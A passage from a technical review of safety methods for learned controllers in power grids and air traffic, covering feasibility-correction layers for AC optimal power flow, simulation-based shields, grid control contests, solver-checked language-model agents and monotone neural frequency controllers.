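where h(s) = 0 are the equations and g(s) ≤ 0 are the inequalities. Each step moves s a little in the direction in which φ falls fastest. In the first two-generator example, φ starts at 5² + 15² = 250. With a step size of 0.2, the first step goes to 57 and 38, and later steps approach 50 and 50, each closing about 15% of the remaining gap. The training loss combines the cost of the corrected answer with the squared size of the correction, so the network also learns to need less correcting.

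The proof that this works needs φ to be smooth and to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

‖∇φ(s)‖² ≥ 2μ (φ(s) − φ*)

Here φ* is the lowest achievable violation and μ is a positive constant. Under this condition, the slope is zero only where the violation equals φ*, so the method cannot get stuck anywhere else. The violation in excess of φ* then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If a feasible point exists, φ* is zero and the steps approach a feasible point.

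If no feasible dispatch exists, the method still converges. With B's cap at 45 MW, the steps settle at about 51.7 and 46.7 MW, which exceeds both caps and misses the total, each by about 1.7 MW. The result looks like a reasonable dispatch, and only the remaining value of φ shows that it isn't. Conventional solvers have a similar limitation. In tests on local distribution grids, *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) found that the learned methods and the solver IPOPT left comparable violations on infeasible cases, though generally at different points.

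The AC equations do not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in general, because their products and sines can create flat spots where limits are still broken. A developer could try to prove the condition for the states a particular grid visits, but a proof for a generic optimisation problem does not automatically apply to that grid. The case for using these methods on AC grids therefore rests largely on tests.

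### Accuracy and speed on a 118-node grid

Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, tested one of the fastest of these methods on AC optimal power flow. It builds on HardNet++, an extension of HardNet to nonlinear limits. HardNet++ treats each limit as linear near the current point, applies a correction and repeats:

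y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here r lists the violations, J holds the slope of every constraint with respect to every output, and ε is a damping term. With ε at zero, this is the calculation that gave 50 and 50 above. Damping makes each step smaller. It also allows a compromise when the equations contradict each other, which matters here because the test grid has 835 constraints on 344 outputs.

Most of the computing time goes into handling J. But few lines are near their limits at any one time, so Goertzen and colleagues include a line only when its loading is above a threshold, 0.8 in their main test. They add a line back if its loading rises above the threshold during the correction. Each iteration used an average of 21.5 of the 372 line-flow constraints (two for each of 186 lines and transformers).

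Across 200 unseen cases, the screened method's dispatches cost 0.18% more than IPOPT's on average, and 0.35% more at worst. It took 6.1 milliseconds per case with 100 iterations. An unscreened version needed 500 iterations and 34.4 milliseconds to reach a similar cost. With 100 iterations, the unscreened version's dispatches were about 3% cheaper than IPOPT's because it had not finished removing the violations.

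Dropping every satisfied limit from the correction worked less well. In the cheapest dispatch, inexpensive generators often run at full output. A correction that omits their output limits until those limits are violated can shift generation to more expensive units while repairing other violations. Even with 500 iterations, the dispatch from such a version cost 2.11% more than IPOPT's.

The screened method still left some violations, which Goertzen and colleagues describe as comparable to those of the 500-iteration version. That version's violations averaged 0.00021 for the equations and 0.00014 for the inequalities. Its largest equation violation was 0.0022, and its largest inequality violation was 0.026, or nearly 200 times the average inequality violation. If these are per-unit values on the test grid's usual base of 100 MVA, an inequality violation of 0.026 would be 2.6 MVA on a line or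 2.6% of nominal voltage at a node.

The convergence theorem assumes a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and a global bound on how fast the constraints can change. Goertzen and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions do not directly cover AC optimal power flow when the network's outputs are unrestricted. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that violations shrink towards zero, not that they reach zero after 100 iterations.

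IPOPT took 11.4 seconds per case and the learned method took 6.1 milliseconds, which would make the learned method about 1,900 times faster. But IPOPT solved the cases one at a time on two processor cores, while the network handled all 200 together on a graphics processor, in about 1.2 seconds. IPOPT's time also looks slow. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a 118-node grid, a network prediction followed by a full solver run took 564 milliseconds. The learned method is about 90 times faster than that, although the hardware and solver settings differ. This is still a large gain for an operator who wants to examine hundreds of demand forecasts.

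The method uses one shared list of lines for the whole batch, so the dispatch for a given demand can depend on which other cases are in the batch. An engineer who reran a single case to investigate an incident might get a slightly different dispatch.

The test also covers only the intact grid. Enforcing N-1 security the same way would mean adding about 69,000 flow limits for this grid, to cover the flows after each possible line failure. Screening would probably remove most of these limits, but the calculation would still have to find the ones that matter.

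### When demand differs from the training data

A network's first proposal can be much worse in unfamiliar conditions, so the correction has more error to fix. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, trained three methods on a 14-node grid with each load within 10% of its normal value. The methods were DeepOPF, which predicts some variables and reconstructs the others from the equations; a physics-informed neural network, which has the grid's equations built into its training; and FSNet. They tested each method on 1,000 cases per scenario and counted a dispatch as feasible only if an AC power flow calculation converged and the resulting state satisfied every limit.

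| Scenario | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Demand moved between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

FSNet's advantage suggests that correcting each answer matters more than teaching the network the equations during training. Its remaining failures may occur because it corrects predicted voltages, but the operator sends only generator settings to the grid, and the grid's physics determines the rest. If the prediction does not quite satisfy the equations, the real voltages and flows will differ from the ones FSNet checked.

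Afrin and Ardakanian therefore added a correction that works on the state the grid would actually reach:

1. Run an AC power flow calculation with the proposed generator settings.
2. Check every limit in the resulting state, and stop if they all hold.
3. Otherwise, calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the total violation.
4. Change the settings by the amount that would remove the violation if the relationship were linear, and return to step 1, with at most 40 power flow calculations in total.

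With this addition, all three methods produced feasible dispatches in every case. They took 64 to 70 milliseconds on average, compared with 220 for a conventional solver. The correction ignores cost, but this did little harm. Compared with the best of five solver runs from different starting points, dispatches cost 4% more with corrected DeepOPF, 10% more with corrected FSNet, and 13% more with a single solver run, which can stop at a local optimum.

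These are very good results on a very small grid. Afrin and Ardakanian do not claim that the correction always converges, and a larger grid would need more computation per step. Still, a power flow calculation is much easier than a full optimisation, and the correction runs only on proposals that fail the check.

### Tracing a voltage violation of 0.0104 per unit

A reported violation can easily lose its context when another paper cites it. For example, the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reports a largest voltage violation of 0.0104 per unit after a projection layer, and describes it as non-negligible but within the ±5% operating band. The number comes from a study of power grids, not heating or cooling, by Nawaz, Mustafa and colleagues, *Physics-informed graph neural network surrogates for real-time transmission–distribution co-optimization*, published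 in *Electric Power Systems Research* in May 2026.

According to the review, the study's network needed between 1,346 and 4,042 solved examples for training and took 0.05 to 0.38 milliseconds per answer, over 4,000 times faster than conventional solvers. The projection layer reduced violations but did not guarantee feasibility without a fallback solver. In a table in the same review, "hard feasibility" is listed as guaranteed by the layer and the fallback together. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the table could easily attribute the guarantee to the network and its projection layer alone.

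The description of the violation is also ambiguous. A voltage 0.0104 past the 1.05 upper limit would be 1.0604, which is outside the band. If the voltage stays within the band, 0.0104 must measure something else, such as an error in the predicted voltage or the distance past a tighter limit. On a 400-kilovolt network, 0.0104 per unit is about 4 kilovolts, and an error of that size could have mattered with a margin as small as Spain's in the Iberian blackout.

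The review also describes a design that clamps predicted voltages to between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, and credits it with deterministic constraint satisfaction. Clamping keeps the predicted voltage in that range, but it does not keep the real voltage there unless the complete prediction also satisfies the power flow equations.

### Falling back on a solver

If violations survive correction, the usual remedy is to check the answer and call a conventional solver if the answer fails the check. *A Hybrid GNN-IZR Framework for Fast and Empirically Robust AC Power Flow* (Shamseldein, 2025) does this for power flow calculations on local distribution grids. A neural network makes a fast prediction, and a two-stage test sends stressed cases to a conventional method. Proofs about a network's worst-case error could in principle identify in advance which inputs need the solver.

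The average time with a fallback is

T = t_network + f × t_solver

where t_network includes the check and f is the share of cases that fail it. Liu and colleagues' results for the 118-node AC grid imply about 11 milliseconds for the network and 553 for the solver. If 1% of cases need the solver, the average is about 17 milliseconds. At 10% it is about 67. If every case needs it, the average is 564, slightly worse than having no network.

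All of the network's AC predictions failed the check on all three grids. The solver corrected them almost perfectly on the 30- and 118-node grids, but the network saved no time. This result depends on the network, which relied only on penalties during training and had no correction layer of its own. A network with FSNet's feasibility rates on the 14-node grid would rarely need a fallback.

Even a rare fallback limits how far an operator can rely on the network's speed. A control room that needs an answer by a deadline must allow time for both the network and the solver, unless it runs them in parallel from the start. Fallbacks also tend to occur in clusters, because the conditions that make the network inaccurate can last for hours. When Liu and colleagues tested their 118-node models on a heavily loaded version of the grid, the prediction error of the best-ranked AC network rose from 0.3%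 to 87%. Only the DC projection and the solver fallback kept violations low. Both used the new operating limits, which the trained networks did not have, so the comparison favours them. But an operator would also have the new limits, and a correction layer can use them without retraining.

The fallback solver can fail as well. On the 300-node grid, it took about 1.6 seconds per case and found no solution in 108 of 1,000 cases, and the network had not found one in those 108 either. Every case had a feasible solution, because Liu and colleagues kept only cases for which a solver had found one when they generated the data.

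## Checking each action in a simulation before it is carried out

Some actions, such as opening a switch or telling a pilot to descend, cannot be adjusted slightly, but a controller can try them in a simulator first. This check does not depend on how the policy works, so it can be used with a neural network, hand-written rules or a language model.

### Propose, predict, then accept or replace

A shield is a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. When it uses a simulator, each decision has four steps:

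1. The policy observes the grid or the traffic and proposes an action.
2. A simulator starts from the same observation, applies the action and predicts the result, such as the loading of every line five minutes later.
3. A rule compares the prediction with the limits.
4. If every limit holds, the controller carries out the action. Otherwise the shield substitutes another action that passes, or a fixed fallback.

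Some controllers use masking, which rules out certain actions before the policy chooses. A mask might exclude a switch that must stay idle for a time after its last operation. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) goes further and allows only switching choices that are "structurally" N-1 secure, meaning that the grid keeps operating after any single outage. The list of allowed choices is fixed in advance, so this method needs no simulation during operation, but it cannot account for the day's demand and therefore cannot rule out overloads.

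A mask can also remove the only actions that would relieve a congested grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared several masks on a 14-node grid with 405 switching actions. Removing duplicates left 203 actions, and an N-1 restriction left 82. Their controller learned fastest and most stably with 203. They suggest that the stricter masks removed unusual configurations that are sometimes needed to route power around severe congestion.

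A one-step check simulates the proposed action up to the next decision. A rollout simulates several decisions ahead, which takes longer but can reveal problems that appear only in later steps.

### An action that passes the check and leaves no way out

Suppose a town imports power over a line that can carry 100 MW. The town also has a generator, now producing nothing, that can raise its output by 5 MW in each five-minute step. Demand will be 98 MW at the next step and 108 MW after that.

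If the controller waits, the line carries 98 MW at the next step, so waiting passes a one-step check. But the generator can then supply only 5 MW by the following step, which leaves 103 MW on the line. After waiting, the controller can prevent an overload only by disconnecting customers. If the controller instead raises the generator's output at both steps, the line carries 93 MW and then 98 MW.

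A two-step rollout can catch this, but the result depends on what the simulated controller does after the first action. In many rollouts, it does nothing. Waiting then puts 108 MW on the line and raising the generator once puts 103 MW on it, so both actions fail. A shield that blocks every failing action has none left, while one that ranks actions by predicted overload still correctly chooses to raise the generator.

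Looking further ahead helps only with dangers inside the longer horizon. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a check that avoids this problem by accepting an action only if a known fallback controller could keep the system within limits from every state the action might lead to. In the example, the fallback is to keep raising the generator's output until the line is safe. This works if the AI raises output immediately but not if it waits, so the check rejects waiting. Each accepted action leaves the fallback available, so the AI always has a safe action to take.

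This guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do and someone to supply the fallback. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) instead works backwards to calculate which actions are safe in each state, with a stated probability, and uses the result as a shield around any learning algorithm. The grid controllers below have no such set of safe states and rely on simulating a limited time ahead.

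### The power network contests

Much of the evidence for grids comes from Grid2Op, a simulator made by the French transmission operator RTE, and its contest series, Learning to Run a Power Network, which ran every year from 2019 to 2023 and again in 2026. As Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a controller acts every five simulated minutes and tries to prevent a blackout, which ends the episode. The simulator disconnects lines that stay overloaded. In the 2026 contest, a line could stay overloaded for three steps before tripping, but it tripped at once if its flow exceeded twice its limit.

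As with Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree, a controller can survive an episode without staying within limits. Its survival should also be compared with doing nothing, a strong baseline because the starting configuration is stable by design. On the 14-node grid, Zetto and colleagues found that a controller that did nothing lasted 847 steps on average, or nearly three days.

The contests also make simulation checks look more reliable than they would be in a control room. In the contests, the same software predicts the result of an action and then simulates the actual outcome, so predictions go wrong mainly because of forecast errors and unannounced outages. In a control room, the software's model of the grid would also be wrong in places.

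### A shield that let lines overload

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, placed a one-step check behind a policy trained on the 14-node grid. Malik describes the thermal limits as hard invariants that hold however good or bad the policy is. The stress test disconnected a line by force in each of 20 episodes, which lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours:

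| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time, but it did not keep line loading within the limit. According to the paper's appendix, it blocks any action predicted to take a line's loading above 0.98, yet the average peak loading was 1.14.

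The appendix also suggests why. When the shield blocks an action, it does nothing instead, without checking whether doing nothing is safe. After a forced outage, the remaining lines may already be overloaded, and they stay overloaded unless someone acts. The main text describes a better method, searching for the safe action closest to the proposed one. But the appendix lists only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting one line. A controller limited to those cannot reconnect a line or move generation elsewhere, so there may often be no safe action to find.

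In a test without forced outages, Malik used the shield to check a policy that picked actions at random, and the grid lasted only 102 of 200 steps. This suggests the same kind of dead end as in the town example. Each disconnection can pass a one-step check but leave the grid a little weaker, until the grid cannot cope with the next rise in demand.

The hierarchical policy did much better, but little of the improvement can be due to the shield, which blocked only one action every four episodes. It is also unclear what the hierarchy consists of. The appendix describes a learned policy on top and the safety check underneath, which would also describe the ordinary policy with a shield. The stress test has no result for the hierarchical policy alone.

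Malik then ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them, and all of them survived the full 200 steps, including the plain policy. Average peak loading was 0.88 for the plain policy, 0.87 for the full system, 0.91 for shielding alone, and 0.98 for the hierarchical policy without a shield. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the shield helps. I would not put much weight on any of these numbers, because Malik gives this grid 118 buses and 59 lines, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines, and the text still contains a note about inserting missing charts.

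*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* provides a better-controlled test of one-step checking. It ran one trained policy for small drones with and without a check, in 100 episodes per setting with about 65 aircraft each. The drones received false satellite positions that made nearby traffic look farther away than it was. Every second, the check calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with those positions. It then tested whether slowing down, holding speed or speeding up would satisfy a condition on distance and closing speed (a barrier function). Of the actions that passed, it chose the one closest to the policy's proposal.

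The check made no measurable difference to how often drones came within 100 metres of each other, even though at least one of the three actions nearly always passed. The paper's explanation is that the policy had learned manoeuvres lasting many seconds, and a check that looks one second ahead interrupts them. When the check predicts a drone's next position, it also assumes that neighbouring drones will hold their speed, although they are all adjusting it.

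Giving the policy the same pessimistic traffic picture, without overriding its decision, worked far better. Averaged over all levels of interference, this reduced these close approaches from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. When positions were accurate, however, it raised them from 0.02 to 0.08. The method also has no proof of safety, because its safety depends entirely on how the policy responds.

### Letting the simulator choose

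*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that gives simulation a larger role. It generates many possible actions, simulates them and picks the best, without a learned decision rule. The team entered it in the 2026 contest, which used a 118-node grid with 186 lines, week-long scenarios and a simulated attacker that disconnected lines without warning.

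When the forecast is bad enough, the controller searches for a remedy:

1. It collects switching actions for each region with a congested line. Most come from a library of 907 busbar arrangements that relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations. Others are small rearrangements near the congestion, or line openings that a quick linear formula ranks as promising.
2. It adds changes to generators, storage and renewable output, some of them calculated by optimisation under the DC approximation.
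3. It simulates each candidate for ten minutes with the full AC equations, applying the action once and then doing nothing.
4. It scores the results. Overloads count heavily, and up to four times more heavily on lines that are close to tripping. Wasted renewable energy and changes to generation count less.
5. It takes the best candidate and adds the best actions from other regions whenever the simulation shows that the combination is better.

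If a line is already overloaded and the chosen action would not last 40 simulated minutes, a further check searches for one that lasts longer. This check uses the DC approximation to help generate candidate actions but chooses between them using the AC simulation, so errors in the approximation do less harm.

The controller completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test. About 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five-minute time step.

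Krame Kadurha and colleagues also removed one component at a time and reran the controller on the same 764 local scenarios. The full version completed 706, compared with 152 for doing nothing. Removing the 40-minute check, which looks further ahead, reduced the total to 688. The check prevented 34 failures but caused 16 others.

The results for an existing optimiser, OptimCVXPY, are stronger evidence for simulation. On its own, it completed only 70 scenarios, fewer than doing nothing, mostly because it led to generation changes that the generators could not deliver. Inside the controller, which simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them, it was the most valuable component tested. Removing it cut the number of completed scenarios from 706 to 631.

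Even so, the controller does not treat a loading of 1 as a hard limit. It generally starts the full search only if it predicts that doing nothing would raise a line's loading to 1.30 or more. If the predicted loading is lower, it adjusts generation, storage and renewables, or waits. This suits a contest in which lines survive short overloads.

Part of the controller's success also depends on a contest rule that no real grid has. The contest's attacker cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore disconnects one such line in each of the three regions whenever the grid's loading is low enough, without simulating the result first. On a real grid, disconnecting these lines would not prevent storms or equipment faults, and it would leave less spare capacity to deal with them.

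Krame Kadurha and colleagues also measured this effect. When the controller stopped opening those lines, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, and it still completed 679 of the 764 scenarios. This is probably a fairer measure of how it copes with outages than the contest result.

Earlier versions included learned components. A network that suggested extra candidates made no detectable difference, and one that ranked candidates performed only as well as the hand-written score. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

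### Planning more than one action

Zetto and colleagues also simulate later decisions. Their controller borrows from AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. When a line's loading exceeds 0.98, the controller runs up to 250 simulations to build a tree of possible futures, and favours the action whose branch survives longest. In the town example, this search could find the plan to raise the generator's output twice, which a rollout that assumes no action after the first step would miss.

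On the 14-node grid, the best version survived 7,937 of 8,064 steps on average, or 98.4%, compared with 91.8% for a strong policy trained with PPO and supported by hand-written rules. These are the best results reached during training, averaged over four runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Most of the performance came from the search itself, since a version with no learned guidance survived 7,220 steps, close to the standard version's 7,486.

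The 98.4% came from training with the simplest reward, which gives 1 point for every step without a blackout. Neither this reward nor the survival figure reflects brief overloads.

### How many actions a controller can afford to simulate

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, measured how long simulation takes on a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions. A controller that simulated candidate actions one step ahead and chose the best took an average of 184 milliseconds per step. Simulating all 66,978 actions would take almost seven seconds even at a tenth of a millisecond each, so the controller must have simulated few actions or none at many steps. The delay would be longest when the grid was under stress.

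Their alternative trains a neural network to predict the highest loading after each action, then lets the policy choose among the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loading. This took 0.9 milliseconds and earned 94.6% of the simulating controller's reward. But it is fast because it replaces the simulation with an estimate, and a wrong estimate can let an unsafe action through. It would be safer to use the network to shorten the list and then simulate the few actions that remain.

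A short list also makes N-1 checks practical. The controller in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates a neural network's ten highest-ranked actions on the intact grid and after each single-line failure, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. With 186 lines, this takes roughly 1,900 simulations, or about two seconds at a millisecond each.

If every candidate action would lead to an overload after some failure, the controller drops the N-1 test and picks the action that is best for the intact grid. This is reasonable, since the controller has to do something, but the requirement then lapses when the grid is weakest. The test also leaves out one line, because losing it sets off a cascade within three steps. A shield like this should at least alert an operator when it relaxes a requirement.

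### Simulating the next hour of air traffic

Agent Mallard applies the same idea to air traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was designed at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Mallard uses hand-written rules to propose clearances (instructions to pilots) and tests them in a detailed simulation of the airspace.

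Mallard works only in airspace with fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side of its centreline, so the two lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so two aircraft in different lanes remain at least 5 nautical miles apart, which is the required minimum. Because the lanes are fixed, Mallard can choose between a few lanes and flight levels rather than every possible heading.

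Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic under several conditions, including different winds and slow pilot responses. It also simulates losing radio contact for 15 minutes, with every aircraft continuing on its last clearance. If the simulation predicts any loss of separation, Mallard classifies the earliest one by how the two aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their courses and their relative speed. It then tries standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one to a lower level. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again, because a fix may create a conflict with a third aircraft. If a sequence of fixes fails, Mallard goes back and tries another.

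Mallard and Malik's shield both use doing nothing as a fallback. Unlike the shield, Mallard commits to a plan only after the lost-radio test shows that doing nothing would stay safe for the next 15 minutes. An aircraft that a controller sends on an open-ended heading might fail that test, whereas one in a lane continues along a known route.

As published, however, the search can apply at most three fixes in one pass, so it could not resolve four unrelated conflicts in the coming hour, even if each had an easy solution. Kent and colleagues say the limit can be raised, but with five options per conflict, three levels of search could already take 156 simulations of the sector, each run under several conditions.

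If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. The published algorithm issues this manoeuvre without simulating it first. Kent and colleagues count any use of the manoeuvre as a failure.

Random simulations can also miss rare problems. If a plan would fail in 2% of possible conditions, 20 independent simulations would all succeed about two times in three. Avoiding a loss of separation in simulation is a lower standard than human controllers must meet. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), assessors saw no loss of separation but recorded six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

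The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly familiar, and in early tests on a few simple scenarios it resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues have not published success rates.

### Language models with a solver behind them

Language models can also propose actions, but their fluency can be misleading if those actions aren't checked. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in realistic exchanges with pilots. The models often sounded like controllers but failed to make correct decisions, and the study recommends keeping language models out of the control loop.

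*Grid-Agent* (2025) puts a power flow solver between a language model and the grid. The model receives a list of violated limits and writes a plan to fix them, such as opening a switch or disconnecting some demand. The system runs the plan on a copy of the grid. If the plan fails to fix the violations or causes new ones, the system discards the changes and asks for another plan. The tests covered seven scenarios on grids of up to 69 nodes, with as many as 29 violations at once. Four of the six language models solved every case, and the two smallest solved 63% and 44%.

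For the smaller models, the solver is useful because it exposes bad plans before anyone uses them, but it cannot supply good ones, so an operator still needs another way to fix the problem. The tests also allowed the models to add batteries to the grid, an option better suited to planning than to an emergency. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a similar system, GridDebugAgent, which repeats diagnosis, action and power flow calculation until no violations remain or it runs out of attempts.

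*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) describes earlier air traffic systems that reverse this order. A conventional solver generates the solutions, and the language model may only filter or rank them. As long as all the solver's options are safe, a poor choice by the model wastes time or fuel but still keeps aircraft a safe distance apart.

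A simulation can check an action only against the grid data and tests it is given. In *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), a language model ran the studies needed before a new customer or generator connects to the grid. In 50 scenarios on a 118-node grid, it chose the right simulation tool 84% of the time. If it chooses the wrong one, a plan may pass a power flow calculation but fail the stability study that the model should have run. *PFAgent* (2026) also warns that general-purpose models asked to write simulation code can silently change the description of the grid. An action may then pass the simulation but be unsafe on the real grid. To prevent both problems, the check should load the grid from the operator's own records, in a form that the language model cannot edit, and run a fixed set of tests that the model does not choose.

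## Controllers that are stable and stay in a safe region by design

When a large power station trips, the grid's frequency starts falling immediately and can reach a dangerous level within seconds. Batteries, solar plants and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can change their output in a fraction of a second. A controller working at that speed has no time to simulate alternatives, so its mathematical form has to make it safe. Researchers have built some learned controllers whose form makes the system stable, meaning that disturbances die away, and others whose form keeps the system inside a chosen region.

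### The swing equation

A generator's rotor speeds up when it receives more power than it delivers and slows down when it receives less. The swing equation describes this for each node i. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, write it as

θ̇ᵢ = ωᵢ

Mᵢ ω̇ᵢ = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here ω is the deviation from nominal frequency, θ is the phase angle, and a dot means rate of change. M is the inertia, p is the net power fed in at the node, and D is the damping that generators and some loads provide without extra control. The controller takes power u out of the grid, so a negative u injects power. The last term is the power that flows out to neighbouring nodes.

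In a rough example, a whole grid acts as a single rotor, and an imbalance of 1,000 MW changes its frequency by 1 Hz per second. If a 350 MW generator trips and nothing responds, the frequency falls by 0.35 Hz per second and is 0.5 Hz below nominal after about 1.4 seconds.

### Why a rising response drains energy

A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero where the system should settle, positive at other nearby states, and falling over time. If such a function exists, the system cannot drift away from its resting point. For a grid, the natural choice is energy:

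V = ½ Σ Mᵢωᵢ² + W(θ)

The first term is the kinetic energy of the frequency deviations. W is the energy stored in the phase angles, which act like springs between neighbouring rotors. Suppose that supply and demand balance at nominal frequency. Multiplying each node's swing equation by ωᵢ and adding up the nodes gives the rate of change of kinetic energy on the left. On the right, the injections and line flows add up to the rate at which the springs release energy, so moving that part to the left leaves

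V̇ = −Σ Dᵢωᵢ² − Σ ωᵢuᵢ(ωᵢ)

Damping always removes energy. The controller also removes energy if u has the same sign as ω, that is, if it absorbs power when the frequency is high and injects power when the frequency is low.

After the loss of a generator, the grid may settle at a new frequency deviation ω*. The controller's contribution then becomes −Σ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)), which is never positive if each uᵢ never decreases as ωᵢ increases. Such a monotone controller meets both conditions if it also does nothing at zero deviation.

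V stops falling for an instant whenever every frequency is at its resting value, even if the angles are not at theirs. Cui and colleagues add a small term to V so that it keeps falling at those instants, and prove that deviations shrink exponentially.

Their theorem covers every starting state in which the angles of connected nodes differ by less than 90 degrees, whatever the frequencies. That looks too broad, because a rotor that starts at a small angle but moves fast enough can swing past 90 degrees. *Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Zhang and Cortés, 2018) gives a more careful theorem for its own controller, covering only states with too little energy to push any line to 90 degrees.

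### A neural network that can only rise

Cui and colleagues build the monotone response from simple units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. For positive deviations, the network computes

f(ω) = Σ qₗ max(ω − kₗ, 0)

where the thresholds k start at zero and increase. Each unit changes the slope by qₗ when it switches on, so the slope after the third threshold is q₁ + q₂ + q₃. The training adjusts the slopes directly, as numbers that cannot be negative, and works out the weights q from their differences.

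Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.1 and 0.3 Hz and the slopes are 20, 5 and 50 MW per Hz. The weights are then 20, −15 and 45. At a deviation of 0.4 Hz, the network absorbs 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 MW. A mirrored half handles negative deviations. The output stays monotone when capped at the inverter's limits.

Every setting of this network satisfies the theorem, even a random one before training. Training therefore affects how well the controller performs, but cannot make the modelled grid unstable. Applying the theorem does not require knowing the inertia, damping or line constants, and each controller needs only the frequency at its own node.

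Cui and colleagues tested the method on a 39-node model of the New England grid with 10 generators. A network they trained without the monotone structure caused large oscillations in simulation, even though its training loss had leveled off normally. The monotone network's average loss, which combines the largest frequency deviation with control effort, was about 11% lower than that of the best linear response. After a sudden rise in load, the largest frequency deviation was similar for both, but the monotone network used less control effort. These simulations used a more detailed generator model than the one assumed in the proof.

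*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the idea to restoring the frequency to its nominal value. Its monotone network acts on a signal that accumulates over time, so the controller keeps adjusting until the deviation is gone.

### The matching result for voltage

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* also cites work on stability-constrained learning for voltage. The basic argument is short. In a linear model of a local distribution grid, a small change in reactive power Δq changes the voltages by XΔq, where X is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that depends on the lines. Let e be the voltage errors, and let each device reduce its reactive output at a rate fᵢ(eᵢ). Then ė = −X f(e), and the function V = ½ eᵀX⁻¹e changes at the rate

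V̇ = −Σ eᵢ fᵢ(eᵢ)

V falls as long as each f has the same sign as its error, so the same monotone network works here if the devices have enough reactive power.

Because a digital controller acts in steps, the steepness of its response must also be limited. If each update shifts the voltage by 2.5 times the error, in the opposite direction, an error of 0.02 per unit becomes −0.03, then 0.045, and keeps growing, even though the response is monotone.

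### Stability does not keep the frequency within limits

A stable grid can still violate a frequency limit. Suppose the single-rotor grid loses 600 MW and its generators and controllers together supply 1,000 MW for each hertz of deviation. The frequency falls smoothly and settles 0.6 Hz below nominal, beyond a limit of 0.5 Hz. A controller that never acts also satisfies the monotone theorem, because damping alone makes the model stable. *Distributed bilayered control for transient frequency safety and system stability* (2019) accordingly lists safety and stability as separate requirements.

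Staying within a limit requires an invariant set, a region that the controlled system never leaves once inside. Zhang and Cortés use Nagumo's theorem, which says roughly that a region is invariant exactly when the motion at its boundary never points outwards. A controller that did nothing until the frequency reached the limit and then acted with full force could meet this condition, but such a jump strains equipment and is sensitive to measurement error.

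A control barrier function makes the response gradual. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must keep

ḣ ≥ −αh

where α is the barrier rate. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

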